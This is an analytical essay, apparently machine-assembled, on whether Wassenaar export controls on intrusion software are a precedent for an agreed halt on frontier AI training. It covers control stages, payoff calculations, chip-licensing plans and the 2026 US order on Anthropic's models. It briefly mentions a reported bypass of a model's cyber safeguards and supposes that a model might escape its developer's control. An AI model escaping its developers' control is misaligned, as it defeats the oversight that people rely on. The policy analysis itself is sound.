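# Export controls on cyber tools as a precedent for halting AI development

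## What the cyber export controls cover and what a training halt would cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a non-binding agreement among 42 states on lists of arms and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses or both defensive and offensive ones. Each state controls exports of the listed items under its own law. The arrangement dates from 1996 and is a looser successor to CoCom, the Cold War committee whose members restricted sales of sensitive goods to the Eastern Bloc. In 2013 the Wassenaar states added certain tools for breaking into computers and phones to their dual-use list. Western companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team had supplied spyware that governments used in human rights abuses around the time of the Arab Spring, and campaigners had pressed for limits on such sales. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak 2025) describes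 the additions as the first international effort to regulate commercial spyware directly.

Export controls on cyber tools are an obvious place to look for a precedent for an international halt on training the most capable AI models. Like the controls, a halt would limit software by agreement between rival states, at least partly for security reasons. Whether a rule about selling cyber tools abroad shows that states could agree to stop building AI depends first on what each rule forbids.

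### Five stages of control

A government can limit a technology at five stages: development, production, possession, transfer, and use. Korzak lists all five to show that the Wassenaar controls target only transfer.

Developing spyware means finding a flaw in a phone's software and writing code that exploits it. Production is barely a separate stage because another copy costs almost nothing to make, though a vendor may still have to configure and package a version for each customer. A police force possesses the spyware once it has a working installation, and uses it when an officer targets someone's phone. Transfer is the sale and delivery, and the Wassenaar controls apply to it only if it crosses a border or, under some countries' laws, involves a foreign national.

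The export controls cover the transfer of cyber tools but not their use, and this gap has mattered in practice. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an investigation into customers of the Israeli spyware company NSO Group, indicated that several EU member states had used the company's products. Korzak notes that this happened without triggering export control frameworks. A European Parliament committee later found that several governments had used Pegasus in violation of EU law, but the finding concerned their use of the spyware rather than its transfer.

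A training halt would apply at the other end of the sequence. The table shows which of the five stages each rule covers, assuming the halt comes with no extra controls.

| Stage | Wassenaar controls on cyber tools | Training halt |
|---|---|---|
| Development | No limit | Forbidden above an agreed level |
| Production | No limit | No separate limit; a trained model needs only copying |
| Possession | No limit | Existing models remain lawful |
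| Transfer | Licence required for listed items | No limit |
| Use | No limit | No limit on models that already exist |

The export control and the training halt have no stage in common. At the transfer stage the halt is weaker, since a company could still sell its existing models to anyone in any country, so the halt is not a stricter version of the export control. Real proposals might add restrictions at other stages, and states already have domestic laws against hacking, but these are separate rules, and a state could accept either rule in the table without them.

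### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members keep two lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods and technologies. Any change needs consensus, so any one of the 42 states can block it. According to the US Commerce Department in the Federal Register (2015), members approve agreed changes at a plenary meeting each December, and each state is then supposed to put them into effect as soon as possible. Most changes are routine technical updates. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, among other things, and dropped certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

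Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on the control list, but each is solely responsible for deciding whether to allow or refuse a particular transfer. A company applies to its own government, which weighs the application under national law. Members tell one another when they refuse a licence for a dual-use export to a non-member, but one member's refusal does not bind the others.

Bromley and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) reports that states differ in how they interpret the list entries, how much evidence they want before refusing a licence, and how willing they are to refuse one. Members also have not agreed on a common human rights test for dual-use exports, even though human rights abuses were the reason for adding spyware to the list.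 They do have a recommendation of that kind for conventional weapons.

The Wassenaar members have made a political commitment rather than signed a treaty, and no inspectors check whether they keep it. The controls get their legal force from EU and national law. EU law makes the list directly applicable in every EU member state, and the EU took over the 2013 cyber entries in 2014. The United States adopted them only in 2021, after a long dispute over their wording, and remained a Wassenaar member in good standing throughout. Bromley and Brockmann count at least 22 states outside both Wassenaar and the EU that apply one of the two dual-use lists. China and Israel are not Wassenaar members. Israel has a large spyware industry, and in Korzak's assessment its controls on intrusion software are less stringent than those the members agreed in 2013.

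National lists can also go further than the common Wassenaar list. The UK government's *Dual-Use List* (2025) marks each entry that comes from Wassenaar with a W. The entries on intrusion software have the mark, but an entry on quantum computers does not, because Britain added it on its own. So the arrangement sets a minimum, and a state can add controls without waiting for the other 41 members.

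In the founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the members described their purpose in terms of the dangers that may arise from transfers. They also promised not to interfere with the right of states to acquire legitimate means of defending themselves. That promise applies to everything they have added to the control lists since.

### What the 2013 entries list

The cyber entries turn on a defined term. "Intrusion software" means software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the protections of a computer or other networked device, in order to extract or change data or to alter how a program runs. Three entries in the category for computers use it. In their current wording, which members last changed substantially in 2017, they are:

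- **4.A.5**: systems, equipment and components "specially designed or modified" for the generation, command and control, or delivery of intrusion software.
- **4.D.4**: software specially designed or modified for those same purposes.
- **4.E.1.c**: "technology" for the "development" of intrusion software.

The British and American export control lists number the main entries on cyber tools 4A005, 4D004 and 4E001.c. Supporting entries extend the control to software for making the listed tools and to technology for developing, producing or using them.

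The first two entries cover the equipment used with intrusion software, not the intrusion software itself. Suppose a company sells a surveillance product to police forces. The intrusion software is the implant, which hides on the target's phone and copies messages. The company also supplies a program that builds a new implant for each operation, a server that delivers it, and a console from which an officer gives it commands. The entries cover these last three items. An analysis on the legal site Just Security drew the same distinction in the original control text, which used "operation" and "communication with" where the current list has "command and control".

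The US government reads the entries this way too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), says in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* that an unpublished, working exploit is not a controlled cybersecurity item. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw to gain access. BIS puts it in the residual class for goods that no specific entry describes, but warns that the separate munitions rules may cover a military one.

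Bromley and Brockmann report that some governments do treat transfers of exploits as covered by these entries, and a representative of a company that develops exploits told them the same. One official made an exception for reporting flaws so they can be fixed. Governments still disagree about this more than a decade after the members settled the text, so "the intrusion software itself is not listed" describes the wording and the American position better than it describes practice everywhere.

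The third entry, 4.E.1.c, matters most for a comparison with AI because it contains the word "development". It covers "technology" for the development of intrusion software, but Wassenaar states have not agreed to control the development itself. In export control language, "technology" means know-how, which can be technical data or help in the form of instruction, training and consulting. A programmer in a member state needs no licence under this entry to write intrusion software, though she may need one to email her design notes to a colleague abroad.

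The neighbouring entries are worded the same way. The UK government also lists technology for developing computers above a certain speed, but that does not ban building them. Even as a control on know-how, 4.E.1.c has large gaps. It does not apply to information exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to a cyber incident, and the US rules exempt published software and technology from export control entirely.

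### Where transfer begins

Because the controls depend on transfer, governments have to decide what counts as one. This is simple for physical goods but harder for software, which can be emailed abroad or kept on a server at home while a customer abroad logs in and runs it. Bromley and Brockmann report that states disagree about whether remote access of this kind is an export and about who the exporter would be. Hackers for hire raise a similar problem. If a firm breaks into a computer for a foreign client and hands over only the stolen messages, perhaps no controlled item has crossed a border. One official told Bromley and Brockmann that it might be better to regulate such services by other means.

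US law also treats some disclosures within the country as exports, which it calls "deemed exports". If a company in Texas shows controlled source code or design information to a foreign national working in its own office, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. This is the part of export control closest to a rule about development, since it can determine who may join a project and what they may see. But it still regulates only the passing of knowledge from one person to another, and a team of only US citizens could do the same work without a licence.

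BIS applied the idea lightly to the cyber entries. The American rule, BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), includes a standing exception that lets exporters send the listed tools to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception generally excludes private parties in certain countries of concern, unless they are, for example, banks or hospitals, or need the item for defensive work. BIS dropped that restriction for deemed exports, so a US firm can often share with a foreign engineer in its own office what it could not send to a private company in her home country. The firm cannot use the exception if she acts for one of the restricted governments, or if it has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into systems without permission.

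### What a training halt would cover

A training halt is an agreed stop to training AI models above a stated level of computing power or capability. Training is the process that turns a mass of data into a working model, and it is the AI counterpart of a programmer writing an exploit. A company that trained a model above the stated level would break the halt even if it never ran or sold the model and no foreigner was involved. The Wassenaar controls would not cover a company that wrote intrusion software under the same conditions.

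If a halt sets its limit by computing power, the usual measure is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. For example, ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of capacity, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days. The developer can calculate this before the run starts, so the limit can prevent a model from being created.

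Export control officials already work with thresholds for computing, but these measure something different from what a limit on AI training would. The same category that holds the intrusion software entries also lists computers with an "adjusted peak performance" above 70 weighted teraflops. An exporter calculates that figure by multiplying each processor's peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others, then adding up the results. Only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more count, while AI developers do most of their training at lower precision. The figure also measures the speed of a machine that someone wants to ship, whereas a limit in FLOP would apply to the total computation someone performs, on machines that may never move.

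The alternative is a capability trigger, which would bring a halt into force when a model reaches a measured ability, such as completing a network attack unaided. This ties the halt more closely to the danger but delays it, because a model can be tested only once it is at least partly trained. The halt would then prevent the model's successors, and the parties would have to settle separately who may possess or use the model itself.

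Offensive cyber capability is a candidate for the trigger for a halt partly because it is dangerous in itself and can be tested. Evaluators can build a simulated network, let a model loose in it and count how often an attack succeeds. A comparable test for biological weapons would need a laboratory and hazardous experiments. AI companies already grade their models on this ability. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework.

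The parties would still have to agree on which version of a model the evaluators test for the trigger. A developer can put filters around a model to block dangerous requests, and the model may score much lower with the filters on than off, so the choice of version could decide whether the halt begins.

### Two uses of a precedent

"Precedent" can mean two things here, and arguments about Wassenaar tend to go wrong when people slide between them.

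"Precedent" can mean evidence about what states will accept, and in this sense what matters is how much governments gave up. In 2013 the Wassenaar members, including Russia and the United States, agreed to require licences for their companies' foreign sales of certain cyber tools. Each state kept the final decision on every sale and remained free to build, hold and use the tools itself. People disagree about how much a concession of that size shows about states' willingness to stop training AI models, depending on whether they regard control of transfer as a milder form of control over development or as something different altogether.

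"Precedent" can also mean a model for drafting. For that purpose, it hardly matters how much the states gave up. A drafter wants to know whether the definitions caught the right things, which exemptions turned out to be necessary, and what happened when 42 governments applied the same text through their own legal systems. Wassenaar could be poor evidence of what states would agree to and still be useful to a drafter, even where its text failed, because anyone writing a capability trigger will have to describe offensive cyber capability in words that leave defenders free to work. Conversely, someone might be impressed that the members reached consensus on cyber tools at all, yet not want to copy any of the wording.

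## The case that the difference in kind breaks the precedent

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement gave up little when they agreed to license exports of cyber tools, and a training halt would cost them a great deal. Someone who thinks this ruins the precedent can argue as follows:

1. An export control binds the seller and leaves the state's own capability intact. A halt binds the state itself.
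2. An export control preserves a lead over other countries. A halt gives one up.
3. An export control takes effect after the thing exists. A halt has to take effect before.
4. A state's acceptance of one rule is evidence that it would accept another only if the other demands the same kind of sacrifice.
5. So agreement to export controls on cyber tools is no evidence of willingness to accept a training halt.

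The argument concerns precedent as evidence of what states will accept, not as a model for drafting.

### How well the premises hold

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), supports the claim about sellers. Members barely limit one another even on transfers. If one member refuses a licence for one of the more sensitive dual-use items and another approves an essentially identical sale within three years, the second only has to tell the others, within 60 days at the latest. France, Russia and Ukraine also stated on record that they view the dual-use list as a reference list. Nothing in the document limits what a member's own army or intelligence service may build. Under a halt, by contrast, a government could not train a model above the agreed level in its own laboratories or pay a company to do so.

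States have also long used export controls to keep a lead over rivals. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) describes the Cold War controls as an American-led system for sustaining the West's advantage by denying, or at least delaying, Soviet access to militarily relevant technology. The 2013 cyber entries had a different motive, since campaigners wanted to keep spyware away from abusive governments, but the entries still didn't require any member to fall behind anyone.

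A halt to AI development would probably require either the leader to give up its lead or the follower to give up its chance to catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a halt capped training at the level American companies have already reached, those companies would stop while Chinese companies carried on up to the cap, closing the gap in about seven months at their present pace. Freezing every developer where it stands would preserve the American lead, but China would then have to accept second place for as long as the halt lasted.

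The premise about timing is right too. An official reviewing an export application can examine a finished product and a named customer. Governments negotiating a halt would have to forbid a model nobody has tested, so they would be guessing at the benefit they gave up and the danger they avoided. Triggering the halt when a model reaches a set capability would help only somewhat, because governments would have tested that model but not the successors they were ruling out.

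The inference depends on the remaining premise, about sacrifice, and there is a good reason to believe something like it. States choose which agreements to sign, so the agreements that exist are disproportionately ones that required little sacrifice. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a related point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states mostly comply with their regulatory agreements, but argued that high compliance often results from how states write the agreements, and that this selection undermines the policy lessons other scholars had drawn.

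They studied whether states keep agreements rather than whether they sign them, but the same worry applies here. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government willing to halt AI training would have had a 95 per cent chance of accepting the cyber entries, and an unwilling government a 90 per cent chance. An observer who initially put the chance that a government would accept a halt at 50 per cent should raise it to about 51 per cent after seeing that government accept the entries. The argument's conclusion is therefore slightly too strong, because acceptance is some evidence, though not much.

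### One laboratory under both rules

A hypothetical laboratory in a Wassenaar member state trains a model that can break into computer networks. Its staff use the model in-house, then the laboratory supplies it to its own government and later sells a copy to a customer abroad. For simplicity, all the staff are citizens and the country's control list includes such models.

Under Wassenaar-style law, a laboratory needs no licence to train a model, however dangerous the model turns out to be. It also needs none to use the model on its own premises or give it to its country's intelligence service, because the model has not crossed a border. The laboratory first has to apply for a licence when it wants to sell the model abroad. If the government refuses, the laboratory loses a customer, but both it and the government still have the model.

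A laboratory breaks a halt when it starts a training run above the agreed level. If it complies, there is no model to use, supply or sell.

The home government could plausibly get the model early. Anthropic, an American AI company, at first restricted its Mythos model to around 40 organisations because it considered the model's offensive cyber abilities too dangerous for wider release. According to one source cited in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), these included the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency.

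A general-purpose model that can also write exploits may well fall outside the current Wassenaar entries, which cover only "specially designed or modified" software. The United States did have an entry for the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration had said it would not enforce it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a US rule effective from 19 November 2026 removes that entry.

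The laboratory could also keep the weights on its own servers and sell access instead of a copy. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the technology then stays in one place while people worldwide can use it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Bureau of Industry and Security opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, which held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that an AI company's customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. So on the traditional reading of American law, a laboratory might take all of these steps without applying for a licence.

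In June 2026 the US government departed from that reading, and what followed complicates the claim that export controls do not affect domestic use. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version, with added cybersecurity safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls this the first time anyone had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

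The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it affected use inside the laboratory. It also cut off Americans. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Mayer Brown reports that the company could not block only foreign customers at short notice. Defense One (2026) then reported, from anonymous sources, that some NSA analysts were losing access to Mythos, though the agency might still have access to earlier versions.

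An export control can disrupt work at home, even for the government that imposed it. In this case the disruption to Americans came mostly from Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality, and it did not last. On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models the following week, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to DW. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes the notice by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which lists export, reexport and in-country transfer as the activities that no longer needed a licence. Training had never needed one, so Anthropic kept both models throughout and remained free under the order to train a more capable successor.

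Lutnick's stated reason also fits the premise about leads. He acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A government can worry about who else might get the models and still want them for itself.

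### What joining is worth to a state

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the same government might agree to an export control but refuse a halt. Each number compares joining with having no agreement.

Suppose an export control costs a state 1 in lost sales. If its rival also complies, the state gains 2, because buyers that neither side wants to arm can't get dangerous tools from either of them. If the rival cheats, it sells those buyers the tools and the state gains nothing. If the rival complies with probability *p*, the expected value of joining is 2*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 50 per cent.

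A state that halts gives up economic and military benefits worth 10. If the rival complies, the state gains 12 from avoiding the danger to both. If the rival cheats, the state gains nothing and loses a further 5, because the rival now has a more powerful model. If *p* is the probability that the rival complies, the expected value of joining is 12*p* − 10 − 5(1 − *p*), or 17*p* − 15. Joining is worthwhile only when *p* is above 15/17, or about 88 per cent.

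A government that puts the chance of its rival complying with either agreement at 70 per cent expects to gain 0.4 from the export control and lose 3.1 from the halt, so it signs the first and refuses the second. An observer could not have used its signature on the export control to predict its answer on the halt.

A halt gives the state a larger net gain than the export control if the rival complies (2 against 1), but a much larger loss if the rival cheats (15 against 1). The halt is hard to justify mostly because the state gives up 10 and gains only 12 even if the rival complies. Protection against being overtaken by a cheat would remove the extra loss of 5, but would lower the probability of compliance needed to justify the halt only from 88 per cent to 83.

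Past export controls give some support to the figures for the export control. Leung and colleagues argue that export controls are most effective when the states imposing them have enough of the market to make a product hard to get elsewhere, which is why the gain of 2 depends on the rival. The cost in lost sales can be serious, and they estimate that controls on cryptography in the 1990s cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars. They also say that a 1999 law on satellite exports contributed to a fall in the American share of the satellite components market from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999, but a law passed near the end of that period can't explain much of the fall.

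If lost sales cost the state 1.8 instead of 1, the export control would need a 90 per cent chance of compliance, which is more than the halt needs. So the halt is harder to accept in this example because of the values chosen.

### The reply from shared danger

The most important of those values is the danger that a halt avoids. Suppose the state puts it at 40 instead of 12 and everything else stays the same. The expected value of joining becomes 40*p* − 10 − 5(1 − *p*), or 45*p* − 15, and joining is worthwhile when *p* is at least a third.

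| Agreement | Net result if the rival complies | Net result if the rival cheats | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | +1 | −1 | 50% |
| Halt, danger avoided worth 12 | +2 | −15 | about 88% |
| Halt, danger avoided worth 40 | +30 | −15 | about 33% |

A government that put the chance of compliance at 70 per cent would now join the halt, and would expect to gain 16.5 from it. The halt still binds the state, gives up a lead and takes effect in advance. Only the government's estimate of the technology's danger has changed. At a danger of 25, a government would need to see a 50 per cent chance of compliance to join the halt, the same as for the export control. Above 25, the halt is easier to accept. The main reply to the argument from a difference in kind is therefore that how far apart the two agreements are depends on how dangerous states think the technology is,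 so their legal form does not settle it.

Finke argues that many of the governments that signed nuclear treaties believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and that this is why states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They might otherwise have considered the inspections too expensive or too intrusive. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at a third or more. The example is weakened by the fact that the inspections fell mainly on states that had promised not to have nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Finke also discusses, is closer to a halt in AI development in that the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a possible military advantage of their own.

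It is unclear whether governments fear AI that much. Finke assumes that the parties to a halt would regard AI as comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. One reason for assuming this is that leading AI figures from the United States and China have signed a statement to that effect, but they do not decide what their governments sign. The other is that states willing to negotiate a halt would probably share the belief. That is likely true, but it leaves open how many states would be willing. The June episode provides a little evidence about the American view. Officials were alarmed enough to issue an order that took two models off the market worldwide, but their remedy was to deny the models to foreigners, and the first exemptions went to trusted partners. They seem to have worried more about who could use the models than about the models existing.

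A greater danger may also make the export control more attractive. If the danger is that hostile buyers will get the technology, the gain from the export control should grow along with the gain from the halt. Raising its gain of 2 by the same factor that takes the halt's from 12 to 40 gives about 6.7. The export control is then worthwhile at a 15 per cent chance of compliance, while the halt needs 33 per cent and so is again harder to accept.

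The gap closes only if the danger arises before any sale, for instance because a model might escape its developer's control. A halt addresses that danger and an export control does not, so the state benefits from its own restraint even if the rival cheats. If 10 of the 40 comes from not having trained such a model itself, the halt is worthwhile at about 14 per cent. Governments will therefore go on preferring export controls if they worry about spies and hostile armies, but may come to prefer a halt if they worry about the models themselves.

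The reply from shared danger shows that states might accept a halt, but it does little to support Wassenaar as a precedent. If governments act out of fear of the technology, the best evidence on whether they would accept a halt is what they believe about AI. A decision made in 2013, largely over human rights abuses, is very weak evidence of those beliefs. Finke reaches a similar view on a narrower question, the conditions under which the parties should relax a halt. States that believed more strongly in the danger would care less about sovereignty, verification and precedent, and Finke ranks precedent last of four considerations, the first of which is how accurately a condition tracks the risk. So the states most likely to agree to a halt may care least about whether it has a precedent.

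### Which differences matter

Defenders of the precedent can also reply that no two agreements are alike, so if any difference disqualified a precedent, there would be no precedents. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* describes a similar attitude among people who want to apply arms control to cyber operations. Most of them concede that existing agreements can't be transferred wholesale, and instead look for particular concepts in them that might be instructive, or study how diplomats negotiated them.

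All precedents are imperfect, but the argument from a difference in kind relies only on differences that change what a state gives up or gets in return, which are the ones that matter for evidence of willingness. If the Wassenaar members had agreed in 2013 to stop developing some class of spyware at home, hardly anyone would dismiss that precedent because spyware is not AI, since it would have shown governments giving up a capability of their own. Wassenaar's status as only a political commitment also matters, though probably less, because states more readily promise what they can apply at their own discretion.

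China has never joined Wassenaar. This difference is not in the numbered argument, but it may weaken the precedent as evidence more than any other. A halt would need the consent of both the United States and China, and the members' agreement on cyber tools is not direct evidence of whether China would consent. That would be true even if the members had agreed to something far stricter than export licences.

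Reclassifying the two rules does not strengthen the precedent much. The Stimson Center treats nonproliferation, which aims to stop weapons spreading to new actors, as one part of arms control, which can also cover their development, production and use. On that definition, export controls and a halt are both forms of arms control, and "difference in kind" starts to sound too strong. But a government deciding whether to sign will look at what it would lose, which is the same under either label.

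Someone drafting a halt can ignore China's absence but has to consider whether the same problem of wording will recur, as it already has with cyber capability. In the June dispute, Anthropic described the alleged bypass of its safeguards as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the same bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anyone writing a capability trigger or an export control on the model would have to decide which of these descriptions the wording should fit.

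The difference in timing affects drafting as well as evidence. The drafters of the 2013 entries could look at spyware that companies were already selling and describe its parts. The drafters of a capability trigger would have to describe an ability that perhaps no model has yet shown, in terms that evaluators could apply once a model showed it. A limit in FLOP avoids this difficulty because drafters can set it without describing what the model will be able to do.

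## The case for Wassenaar as a first step towards a halt

The small sacrifice Wassenaar required of its members matters less if a halt could begin as a loose arrangement and grow stricter. Governments would agree on a list of things to control and enforce it under their own laws, then add binding rules and inspections once they trusted each other more or feared AI more. People who hold this view need evidence from Wassenaar that a loose arrangement can start quickly, keep up with the technology and lead to something stronger, but they don't need evidence that states would accept a halt today.

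The main attraction of starting with Wassenaar is speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build, and that AI is advancing fast enough to need institutions sooner.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include Wassenaar in a detailed plan for a halt, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They wrote it through AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and one of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Their "Compute Pause Button" is a set of controls on AI chips that would let governments stop any training run above an agreed number of FLOP.

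### What the Pause Button paper takes from Wassenaar

The paper draws on four earlier cases. Two are treaties with inspectors, on nuclear and chemical weapons, which it calls the "strongest precedents". The others are Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use, and Wassenaar. The paper classes Wassenaar as "soft law", meaning that members comply because of peer pressure and shared norms rather than a treaty obligation.

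Al Ramiah and colleagues like Wassenaar's shared, regularly updated lists and see them as a blueprint for setting and revising thresholds for AI chips. They also like that members can enforce controls nationally without first creating an international agency, and that members share information on refused licences, which can expose a suspicious buyer who tries one country after another. They suggest Wassenaar as a possible foundation for early cooperation while binding agreements are not yet politically feasible.

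They concede that Wassenaar has no inspectors, is enforced unevenly, does not include China and works poorly against deliberate evasion. They also cite Lewis and Goldstein's 2015 study, which argued that Wassenaar had no noticeable effect on weapon sales because the economic incentives to sell were so strong. They conclude that voluntary measures will not be enough for frontier AI, and that any arrangement like Wassenaar would have to become "a much stronger regime".

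The argument is weakest on how a loose arrangement would become a binding halt. The paper suggests that early cooperation builds trust, norms and institutional memory, which is plausible, but in none of its four cases did a loose arrangement become binding. Wassenaar itself replaced the stricter CoCom and is still non-binding thirty years later. A loose arrangement on AI might still tighten, because CoCom's members relaxed their controls after their main adversary had collapsed, whereas governments that came to fear AI more each year would have a reason to make their arrangement binding, though Wassenaar's members have never done so.

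### Where the paper puts Wassenaar to work

In the Pause Button plan, Wassenaar is mainly a model for controlling chip exports. A Global AI Oversight Council, perhaps under the G7 or the United Nations, would decide which chips need a licence, sort buyers into classes and set quotas for how many chips each could buy. National agencies would grant or refuse the licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that this framework "draws directly from the Wassenaar Arrangement", although they add built-in chip identifiers and inspections of major buyers, neither of which Wassenaar has. They also cite Wassenaar as one model for the body that would run a worldwide registry of chip production.

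Suppose a company already has 10,000 advanced chips in a data centre in its home country, which makes its own chips. The company starts a training run of 10^26 FLOP, although the agreed ceiling is 10^25, a figure the paper mentions as a common proposal. The table lists what each part of the plan would do about this run, which shows how far the plan would go towards a halt.

| Part of the plan | Precedent the paper cites | Effect on this company |
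|---|---|---|
| Export licences for chips | Wassenaar | None, since no chip crosses a border |
| Registry of chip production and sales | Nuclear Suppliers Group, Wassenaar | Shows who bought the chips |
| Quotas on chip production | American quotas for controlled drugs, OPEC's limits on oil output | Makes it harder to add more chips |
| Offline licences | Intel processors with features that can be unlocked after sale | Stop the run when the chips use up their allowance |
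| Inspections of data centres | Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections | Could detect the run |

An offline licence lets a chip perform a fixed number of operations, after which the chip slows down or stops until an outside authority renews the licence. If each of the company's chips had an allowance of 10^21 operations, the run would stall at 10^25. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, each chip would use up its allowance in about 29 days. The paper estimates that developers could add these licences to existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the software built into the hardware, but warns that a well-resourced operator might tamper with it.

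The export licences and the registry, the two parts modelled on Wassenaar, would not stop this company. The licences would matter far more to a company that had to import its chips, and the registry would help inspectors know where to look. But the paper bases its methods for catching and punishing someone who trains above the ceiling on the nuclear and chemical treaties. It therefore supports Wassenaar as a model for one component of a halt, but gives little support to the idea that the halt itself could develop from Wassenaar.

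### How fast a consensus regime can move

Wassenaar started within two years of CoCom's end in 1994, but its founders included states that had been controlling similar goods together for decades. Governments starting an arrangement on AI chips would have less shared practice to build on, though they could borrow from existing chip controls.

Keeping the controls up to date is harder. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that regulators must be able to revise the FLOP ceiling quickly, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation a developer needs to reach a given ability. Wassenaar's procedure is yearly and requires unanimity, and adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. National governments may then be slow to adopt the change. The United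 States took eight years to adopt the 2013 cyber entries.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to train a dangerous model halves every year. After three years, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP to give the same protection. If the parties needed those three years to agree on the change, a developer could by then lawfully train a model that would have required eight times as much computation as the ceiling allowed when they set it.

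Disagreement between members can also stop new entries. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar list since invading Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) states that the international export control regimes made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult. The Commission is not neutral about Russia, but the blockage is probably real, because many other governments have since written their own controls.

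Even so, the members have continued to agree on some changes. The EU's 2026 list includes changes from the international regimes that, according to the National Law Review (2026), mostly relax existing controls. For example, the power at which certain industrial lasers need a licence rose from 1 kilowatt to 2, and rechargeable battery cells now need one only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. A government that vetoes new controls has little reason to veto changes like these. But a ceiling on AI training would need to be lowered as algorithms improved.

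One argument for keeping the veto anyway is that the United States and China might refuse to join a halt in which other states could outvote them. The drafters could keep the veto but change what happens when the parties disagree. Under Wassenaar, a disagreement blocks any new control. In a halt, the ceiling could fall by a fixed percentage each year unless every party agreed to keep it where it was, so any one party could ensure that the reduction went ahead. States would be slower to sign such an agreement, because each would give up its power to block the next reduction.

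### Going round the veto

The EU found its own way around the consensus rule. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed to add blocked items to the EU's list through delegated acts. The Commission adopts these regulations itself, and they take effect unless the Parliament or the Council of member governments objects, normally within two months. The Commission can use this power only to match commitments that the member states have accepted internationally, so the states had to accept some first. On 23 May 2025 all 27 told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these as commitments within Wassenaar even though Wassenaar had not added the items to its list.

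The new entries, known as the 500 series, came into force in November 2025 and included quantum computers and the most powerful AI chips. That was almost 22 months after the Commission's proposal, but less than six months after the member states made their commitments. The states made further commitments on 15 April 2026, which took effect on 20 November, about seven months later. This is much faster than three years, though it covers only the time from agreement to law and excludes the earlier negotiations.

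According to the National Law Review, the second round extended the chip controls to some less powerful data-centre chips. The 2025 entry covered chips with a "total processing performance", a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The 2026 list adds data-centre chips between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density, which is roughly the same measure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. For example, a data-centre chip with a performance of 4,800 and a relevant area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6, so the 2026 list covers it even though it fell below the 2025 threshold. The update also extended controls to more of the equipment for making advanced chips.

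The Pause Button paper recommends the same legal device, the delegated act, for keeping a FLOP ceiling up to date. It cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission revise computing thresholds this way without a full parliamentary vote. The EU's experience with chips suggests that this works, but only because the member states had already given the Commission the power for a fixed term. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission asked for another five years. No international body has an equivalent power over the United States and China.

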